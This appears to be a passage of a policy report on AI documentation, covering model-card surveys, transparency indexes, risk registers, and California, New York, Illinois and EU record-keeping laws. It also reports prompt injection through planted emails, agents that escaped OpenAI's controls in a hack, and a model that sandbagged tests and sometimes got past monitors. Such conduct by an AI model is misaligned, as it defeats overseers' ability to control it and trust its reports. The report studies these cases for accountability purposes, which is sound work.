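For a closer test, researchers could plant faults for auditors to find. Half of the auditors could receive the retailer's register and card along with its raw logs, and the other half only the logs. One fault could be a likelihood score in CS-017 that somebody lowered a week before the test results existed. Another could be a register with no row for store credit, although the agent could issue it. The researchers could then count how many faults each group found and how long it took. To add a motive for concealment, they could have a separate team prepare the documents and pay it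 a bonus for every fault the auditors missed.

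## Surveys of published cards and of registers in use

Surveys collect documents that developers have published and count what is in them, whereas in the experiments researchers prepared the cards. The surveys cover many model cards and smaller numbers of companies and AI agents, but they barely cover risk registers, which companies seldom publish.

### Thirty-two thousand model cards

The largest count is now mainly of historical interest. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, though the paper gives 44.2%, which does not match its own counts. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most of those without cards had few users.

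Software then searched each card for keywords that indicate a particular section, such as any mention of CO2 for environmental impact.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model, which they already knew. The sections on evaluation and limitations, which would matter more to an auditor, were often thin. Only 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section, and 26.9% of those sections gave results, so about 4% of all cards had an evaluation section with results. The true share of cards with results is probably somewhat higher, because some developers may have put them under another heading. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections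 contained a disclaimer, such as a warning not to treat the model as a diagnostic tool. These disclaimers may protect the developer, but they don't provide test results.

Training tools that also write part of a model's card produced 85% of the sections on environmental impact. Over time, sections on training and environmental impact became more common, while other sections became rarer. This fits the concern that automated documents mostly record what the software already measures.

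Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each card took about 40 minutes. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card. The estimated effect is a difference between two differences:

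effect = (change with a new card) − (change without one)

The cards were posted in two batches, a week apart. In the later batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% CI 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the earlier batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was slightly negative.

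The paper suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. But the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through it too. With only 16 models in the later batch, one or two that happened to become popular could account for much of the 29%. Even a reliable increase in downloads would show only that cards attract users, and an inaccurate card might attract just as many.

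*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Roughly 60% listed uses the model was not meant for, and about 20% covered interpretability, which is how far people can understand why a model gives its answers. The rise on evaluation from 15% in the older study to over 90% does not prove that developers have improved. The newer study chose cards across a range of model types and sizes, whereas the older one took every card on the site, including thousands for models that hardly anyone used. In 2022, the most downloaded models were already three times as likely as the average model to have an evaluation section.

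### A hundred questions for each company

Model cards on a sharing site give little information about the companies with the most widely used models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 such companies on what they had made public about themselves and their flagship models. The index, now in its third edition, has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its risks, and 36 cover what happens after release.

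The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports that answered each indicator. They compiled reports for six more from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company then saw its draft score and could correct or add information, which raised scores by an average of 9.7 points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. (One passage gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the higher figures fit the published average.)

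The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling in 2025, but much of the fall may come from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. A company could once earn a point for a loose description of its model's capabilities, but now has to list the ones it trained for. Every company in the index wrote its own report in 2024, but only seven of 13 did in 2025. Those seven scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because a company can publish new facts in its own report.

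The trend is also unclear among companies that appear in more than one edition. Seven of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions scored lower in 2025, but the six in all three editions scored about 7 points higher on average in 2025 than in 2023. Among those six, AI21 Labs rose 41 points and Meta fell 23.

Individual answers to questions that did not change are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs reported training data of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025.

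The index is more useful to an auditor for what it shows about tests. It records whether companies list what they considered, report results, and release the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the tests.

| Companies out of 13 that disclose | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of what they trained for, considered or added | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
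| Code and prompts to repeat the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly every company published capability results, which help to sell a model. Fewer companies publish results on risk, and Wan and colleagues suggest one reason is that these can expose a company to lawsuits. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or answers the model had already seen.

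### Agents without cards of their own

The retailer's refund agent has more in common with the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and correspondence with developers. They wrote "None" where they confirmed that something was absent and "None found" where they found no public information. Risk registers would benefit from the same distinction, since a blank evidence field could mean that nobody ran a test or that nobody filed the result.

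The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). The gaps were largest for platforms on which businesses build their own agents, where 66% of these fields were empty.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Another passage counts two.) For most of the others, the closest substitute is the underlying model's card. A model's card is weak evidence about an agent, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, instructions and permissions. At the retailer, for example, one added sentence let four planted emails through.

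According to Staufer and colleagues, the marketing and sales software company HubSpot reports that a security firm ran a penetration test (a simulated attack) on its Breeze agents, but gives neither the method nor the results. The disclosure is of little use to a buyer, who cannot tell from it whether the agents withstood the attack.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found the same imbalance, with plenty of public information on what agents could do and little on safety. It had broader entry criteria and covered more agents, including some from universities, so the choice of agents probably does not explain the pattern.

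These counts are now nine months old, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does cover some agents in its appendices. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries in the index but commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents, so they may have run some of the missing tests without publishing the results.

### What makes a reported test checkable

A survey that records only whether a card mentions a test counts one sentence the same as ten pages. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a more detailed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with worked examples of good reporting. It responds to reports that often lacked enough information for outsiders to judge the quality of the tests. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist while they write, and reviewers can use them to grade the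 finished report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 against these criteria, partly to learn which ones are hard to meet. All three reports predate the standard, so the comparison describes what developers were doing without it and cannot show whether they would follow it.

The need for detail is not limited to weapons tests. Suppose the retailer's card states that the refund agent "resisted 98% of planted instructions". To check that claim, a reader would need to know:

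- **How many attempts there were.** If the agent resisted 49 of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from 89% to 99.9%. If it resisted 4,900 of 5,000, the interval is 97.6% to 98.4%.
- **What exactly the engineers tested.** An agent with its refund tool switched off cannot issue a false refund.
- **How they scored the replies.** An agent might prepare a false refund and then stop for a human's approval. Some testers would count that as resistance and others as a failure.
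- **How hard the attackers tried.** Emails copied from a public list are easier to resist than emails that somebody rewrote until one worked.
- **What result would have stopped the release, and when the retailer decided on it.** A limit chosen after the test can always be one that the agent passes.

The reader also needs some of the emails, or a way to run new ones against the same version.

Developers object that such details help attackers, and for weapons tests the questions may be dangerous to publish. That is a reason to show the questions only to trusted outside testers, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of attempts or the limit. The transparency index offers a partial comparison, since one of its indicators covers how a company protects its model from theft. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security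 as a reason for withholding other information.

### Counting what is there

A survey's count can show that a section exists or that the searchers found none, though a better search might find one. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources as the human team. On average, the agent found more than the humans on 13 of the 100 indicators per company and less on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that took an expert to reject.

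Counts are much worse at showing whether an entry is true. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* drew 50 of its cards from popular Hugging Face models and graded all of them, along with the rest of its cards, against a list of questions. The researchers noticed early on that they could not reliably judge whether a card described a model's scope accurately and clearly, because each grader would have needed to know the model almost as well as its developer did.

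The transparency index quotes IBM's scores on seven kinds of harmful output as a good example of direct reporting. The scores are labelled Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, but the index lists IBM's flagship as Granite 3.3. The scores may be accurate, but a reader who assumes they describe version 3.3 could be wrong. The index also awards some points for an explanation in place of a fact. For instance, a company that does not know its model's energy use can earn the point by naming the supplier who does.

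Surveys are worst at detecting omissions that nobody has thought of, because the people counting need a list of what to look for. In a survey that checked risk registers for the fifteen fields described earlier, the retailer's register would score 180 out of 180 if it had twelve rows with every field full. It would get the same score if the agent had just gained the power to issue store credit and nobody had added a row for it. Adding that row but leaving it half empty would make the register more useful and lower its percentage score.

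Scores can also rise as companies get used to the questions. Wan and colleagues supplied example answers for the first time in 2025, and nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples. Using the same format makes companies easier to compare, but part of any later increase in scores may come from practice at filling in the form.

### Registers in use

None of these surveys counted risk registers or measured how often AI companies update them or change a decision because of them. Both matter more to an auditor than whether a register exists.

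The review by Ziosi and colleagues covers risk management from planning to mitigation. To keep its scope manageable, it leaves out recording, monitoring and review, the stages at which staff keep a register up to date. It reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, which suggests that many registers lack rows for misuse.

Other evidence is indirect. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but outsiders cannot tell from a framework whether anyone is following it. Staufer and colleagues found references to a safety framework for 15 of the 30 agents they examined, and to at least one compliance standard for 25. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 would be fairly good evidence of a register or something like it, because the standard requires risk assessment. However, the 25 also include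 agents with certificates for general information security, which reveal much less about AI risks.

Studies of registers in older industries would help only in part, because the hazards of a chemical plant change mainly when somebody alters the plant or its process, while the retailer's agent changes every two weeks. If the owner of CS-017 reviews the row once a quarter, on the day of a release, the version she reviewed runs for only two of the 13 weeks, or about 15% of the time. A survey that checked only whether she met her review dates would still find every review on time.

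To measure how current a register is, researchers would have to compare it with the system's history. For each row, they could check whether anyone had reviewed it since the last change to the model, instructions or tools. They should also check whether the review changed any scores or controls, because an owner can renew a review date without rereading the row.

It is harder to find out whether a register changes decisions. Researchers could first check whether each entry was made before the release, since a later entry can't have influenced the decision. They could then count the releases that staff delayed, narrowed or cancelled while citing a particular row. One example is the candidate that the retailer's pipeline blocked on 1 October because it failed the test for CS-017. But the engineers might have run the same test without a register. To measure the register's effect, a large company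 could introduce registers to its teams in random order and compare blocked releases and incidents between the teams that have one and the teams still waiting.

A study of registers in use would probably make the practice look better than it is, because companies with neglected registers have little reason to give researchers access. Interviews are easier to arrange, but the people responsible for a register have an interest in describing it as up to date. Researchers could ask each owner when they last changed a score, then check the answer against the edit history. Doing this at even a few companies would show how far to trust the answers from companies that allowed only interviews.

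## What the law requires developers to record

The surveys counted documents that companies had mostly chosen to publish. Laws have begun to require some of these documents from the largest AI developers. They can also cover records that a company would not publish, such as its assessment of the risks of using a model internally before release.

The retailer would have to record very little. California's law applies to developers of the most powerful models, and the retailer only rents one. The EU AI Act also covers companies that use AI, but its heaviest record-keeping rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses loan applicants. An agent that refunds orders is not on that list, so neither law requires the director to keep CS-017. The bank's mortgage assistant would become high-risk if the bank used it to judge customers' creditworthiness.

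### Who sees the records

A developer publishes some of the records the law requires, sends others to a regulator in confidence, and keeps the rest in case an inspector asks for them. The table lists them in that order. SB 53 is the California law, and the Code is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments developers can sign to show they meet the Act.

| Who sees it | Document | When | How long the developer must keep it | Maximum penalty |
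|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | SB 53: safety framework | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | Five years, for redacted passages only | $1 million per violation |
| The public | SB 53: transparency report | By the release of each new or substantially modified model | Five years, for redacted passages only | $1 million per violation |
| California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | SB 53: summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No period set | $1 million per violation |
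| The same office, in confidence | SB 53: incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | No period set | $1 million per violation |
| The EU's AI Office, in confidence | The Code: Model Report | By release, with later updates | Ten years, for supporting records | Fines under the Act: €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Authorities, on request | AI Act: documentation of a general-purpose model | Before sale, then kept current | Ten years, under the Code | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
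| Authorities, on request | AI Act: technical documentation of a high-risk system | Before sale, then kept current | Ten years | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Authorities, on request | AI Act: automatic logs of a high-risk system | During operation | At least six months | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

For large companies, the EU limit is the higher of the two amounts. A developer with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

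### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". SB 53 put that advice into law, and an analysis for the California Legislature called the bill "a very light-touch approach".

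The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects. The subjects include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could be dangerous, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using its models internally.

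Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, and a system card can serve as the report. Smaller developers need only include a website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.

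The card for GPT-6 Astra is far longer than this minimum, but a much shorter card could comply. The law does not require developers to record the number of attempts in a test or the result that would have stopped the release. It also defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Prompt injection against a refund agent falls well short of that, so the retailer might find nothing about it in a compliant card.

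Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

A developer may redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An auditor with access to that information could therefore check in 2030 what a developer redacted from a system card in 2026.

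SB 53's retention rule requires a company to keep any text it redacts from a document, but doesn't seem to cover information the company never included. The law also sets no retention period for test logs, approvals or the full assessments behind the summaries. A developer could publish a summary, delete the test results a month later and still comply with the rule.

Deleting test results would be unwise, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, but a developer that had deleted its results would find it harder to show that its statement was reasonable.

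**Warnings from staff.** The law protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director does not go to that person. These records could be among the most useful the law creates for auditors, because they can show that the board received a warning, and when.

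Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would break the law without facing these penalties.

### An attack that fell outside the law

Incident reporting is meant to alert states to events like the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. But the attack fell outside California's disclosure rules, and the public learned of OpenAI's part in it from OpenAI itself, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

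SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

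An attack that steals data but injures nobody can meet the second definition only if the damage passes $1 billion. The fourth definition is more open to argument because the agents did escape OpenAI's controls, but it also requires deception against the developer and evidence of greater catastrophic risk. The developer is also the first to judge whether its own incident qualifies.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and the narrower law that replaced it, considered the replacement a mistake.

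California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is claiming unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

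The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, the state knows roughly how many incidents there were but still lacks most of the records. SB 53 would not help it get them, because the law requires developers to send reports and summaries but does not give officials the power to inspect the underlying records.

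### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a risk register. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that developed it) must run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and estimate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and adopt measures against them. It must then judge whether the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand.

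A register like the retailer's would hold most of this information. The main omission is that Article 9 does not require a named owner for each risk, although Article 17 requires the provider to set out the responsibilities of its management and staff.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on sale. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, changes over the system's life, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An auditor could compare those dates with the history of scores in a risk register.

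Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but Article 19 lets them delete the automatic logs required by Article 12 after six months unless another law requires longer. Suppose software rejects a job applicant on 3 March and she complains in October. The provider must still have the documents that describe how the software works, but it may have deleted the log of her application in September.

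High-risk systems don't have to meet these rules yet. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the refund agent, have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, a developer must document how it trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, so the retailer could ask for facts that the public system card leaves out. The developer must also publish a summary of its training data. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from these developers, evaluate their models and fine them.

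The Code adds a Model Report for the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a Model Report, the developer has to explain why the risks are acceptable, describe how it decided to proceed, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The Astra card lacks much of this, including OpenAI's limit on further losses of monitorability.

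The Code also calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are too few to check a score, but they can show what the developer counted as a pass. Outsiders will rarely see the samples, because signatories send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### New York, Illinois and outside auditors

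New York and Illinois have largely copied California's law, with nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed much more from California's law, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two, as the privacy association IAPP notes. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

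New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law in two ways that matter for records. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline favours companies that already keep good logs, because three days is little time to reconstruct what an agent did.

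Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely mirroring the California and New York laws. SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers' compliance, starting in 2028. These audits could do more for record-keeping than any retention rule in SB 53. A developer that expects an auditor every year has a reason to keep the test results behind its summaries, because the auditor needs more than a summary to confirm it.

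In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors and assessors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety. Newsom also ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect faster, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

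The US federal government has no comparable law, but it can set conditions as a customer. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies buying large language models, in memorandum M-26-04, to obtain documents from vendors, including model, system or data cards. The documents were meant to show whether the models were truthful and ideologically neutral, so a card that satisfied an agency might contain little about safety. An agency can still enforce the requirement by refusing to buy from a vendor that sends nothing, whereas California has to go to court.

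### Letting developers write the rules

All three state laws let developers decide what their safety frameworks contain. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest defence of this approach. Singer and colleagues argue that if policymakers regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave society exposed to serious risks. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own practices and requires them to disclose the evidence. Officials can then verify the companies' claims and write better rules later.

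The report discloses that several of its writers have since changed jobs. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries, and another at Anthropic, which must send them. Both are well placed to know how the law works in practice, though neither employer is neutral about it.

Carnegie is not alone in supporting this approach. John Bailey, who compares the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A Brookings article presents SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments that officials can enforce.

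Developers write their own rules under SB 53, so they can write weak ones. The law requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, a word that *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also highlights in its summary, but it sets no minimum standard for the approach. The duty to follow the framework may even reward vagueness. A company can be caught breaking a promise to hold back any model that scores above 80% on a test, but it is almost impossible to catch one breaking a promise to weigh all test results carefully.

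A company can also change a rule in its framework that it finds inconvenient, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. As the law is worded, a developer could relax a limit on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that the old limit would have stopped, and publish the new framework on 31 March, so outsiders would learn of the change four weeks after the release. They would still see both versions and the reason for the change, which they could not count on when frameworks were voluntary.

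Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law also lacks a systematic way to verify compliance. It predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events in 2026 largely matched this prediction. SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, and the state began investigating after the attack became public.

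That is a better reason to add to disclosure than to drop it. Without the published frameworks, an auditor in Illinois would have no commitments to check a company against. But a company whose framework commits it to little can easily pass a compliance audit, so someone other than the company has to set a minimum.

On 18 November, experts advising Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards and that licensed auditors test models against them and give regulators their findings unredacted. Regulators would then lose less information when a developer redacts its records or never writes up evidence. The experts also want the state to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The proposals have no legal force until the legislature acts.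 Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, Newsroom America reported in *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

In June, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt the requirements of the three state laws and override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A single national law would spare developers from tracking several sets of duties. But if Congress copied the California text unchanged, it would keep the narrow retention rule and the narrow definition of an incident, and the states could no longer correct either.

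The experts also want to cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours and to broaden incident reporting. The broader reporting matters more, because the present law covers only four kinds of critical incident, and a 48-hour deadline for those would not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

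## Company claims checked against published system cards

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so anyone can compare a company's framework with its system cards to look for promises it has not kept. The Midas Project, a non-profit that describes itself as a watchdog, did this with OpenAI twice in 2026 and both times alleged that the company had broken the law.

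### Twelve expected entries

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation (such as election interference), CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents) and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also describes tiers 1 to 3, which rank models by how dangerous their abilities are.

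In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of OpenAI's three major releases since May came with a tier in any of the four categories, which would leave all 12 expected entries missing.

| Category | Tiers in the framework | GPT-5.6 preview (June) | GPT-5.6 (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
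|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1 to 3 | No tier | No tier | No tier, but rated Critical under an older framework |
| CBRN | 1 to 3 | No tier | No tier | No tier, but rated High for biology and chemistry under the older framework |
| Harmful manipulation | Not defined | No tier | No tier | No tier |
| Loss of control | 1 to 3 | No tier | No tier | No tier |

All 12 entries are missing, but OpenAI did not clearly promise all of them. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than testing beforehand. It has defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, so nobody could have filled in the three entries for it, which leaves nine.

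The wording on the other nine is loose. OpenAI writes that it uses the tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews them when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It commits only to publishing "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting. Most readers would expect those details to include the result, but OpenAI could argue that test scores also count as details.

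The framework also treats a public document and a confidential one as the same. OpenAI writes that it records its results in a Model Report, which it says is what California's SB 53 calls a transparency report. But the transparency report is public, while the Model Report goes to the EU's AI Office in confidence. OpenAI may therefore have assigned tiers in a document the public cannot read, though SB 53 would still require it to publish a summary of the assessment and the results.

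A reader can work out Astra's missing tiers for cyber offence and CBRN from its system card. The card rates the model under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels, High and Critical. The framework's definition of Critical hacking ability is almost word for word the definition of tier 3 for cyber offence, and its High level for biology and chemistry matches tier 2 for CBRN. Astra's ratings therefore put it in tier 3 for cyber offence and tier 2 for CBRN. Forlini reports that the cards have no section corresponding to any of the four categories, but this is overstated for these two.

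Loss of control can't be translated this way because the older framework has no level for it. That framework sets levels for a model's ability to speed up AI research, and lists related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, as subjects for further study. In the newer framework, a tier 1 model deceives only in narrow scenarios where testers prompt it heavily. A tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers).

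The Astra card contains evidence for both tiers. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, which points to tier 2. When told to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could get past internal monitors only sometimes, which falls short of "reliably". Astra was following instructions in all of these cases, as in tier 1. Readers cannot tell which tier fits, and OpenAI's own answer would have shown how it weighed the evidence.

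The allegation is therefore strongest on loss of control, where no other part of the card supplies the judgement that the missing tier would have given. On cyber offence and CBRN, the dispute is mostly about labels, at least for Astra.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident in its compliance. It added that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI (2026) had described the two documents in nearly the same words when it announced the newer one in May. The Preparedness Framework's continuing role explains why the cards use High and Critical, but it does not answer the allegation, because OpenAI names the newer document as its framework under California law.

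The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The older one covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer one, like SB 53, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would meet the newer threshold but fall far below the older one. A decision that Astra's risks are acceptable under the older framework therefore doesn't settle whether they are acceptable under the newer one.

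OpenAI could have avoided most of this by adding four lines to each card, one per category, giving the tier and the date of the decision. The line for manipulation could have read "no tiers defined yet", so readers would at least have known that the blank was deliberate.

### One table row, two readings

The earlier case concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The newer framework did not yet exist, so the Midas Project compared the release with the Preparedness Framework and alleged that OpenAI had left out required safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

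The dispute turns on one row of a table. For High cybersecurity, the row contains:

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| Associated risk | More frequent and larger cyberattacks; also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that gets past OpenAI's own technical controls |
| Safeguards | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release; protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |

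The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally and concluded that OpenAI needed protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, because the model had High cyber capability. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and explained that it had meant to require this protection only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to mount a serious cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

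The table gives OpenAI some support. Its safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard presumably addresses a risk listed beside it, and the risk that a model escapes OpenAI's controls appears there only together with autonomy. A second table gives similar support. Its row on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. If that requirement applied to models without autonomy, it would also have covered the recent GPT-5 models that OpenAI had rated High for biology. So either OpenAI had failed to meet the requirement for some time, or the requirement assumes autonomy.

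On the other hand, the row does set a condition for this safeguard, large-scale internal deployment, and that condition does not include autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The literal text favours the Midas Project, but OpenAI's reading is at least arguable.

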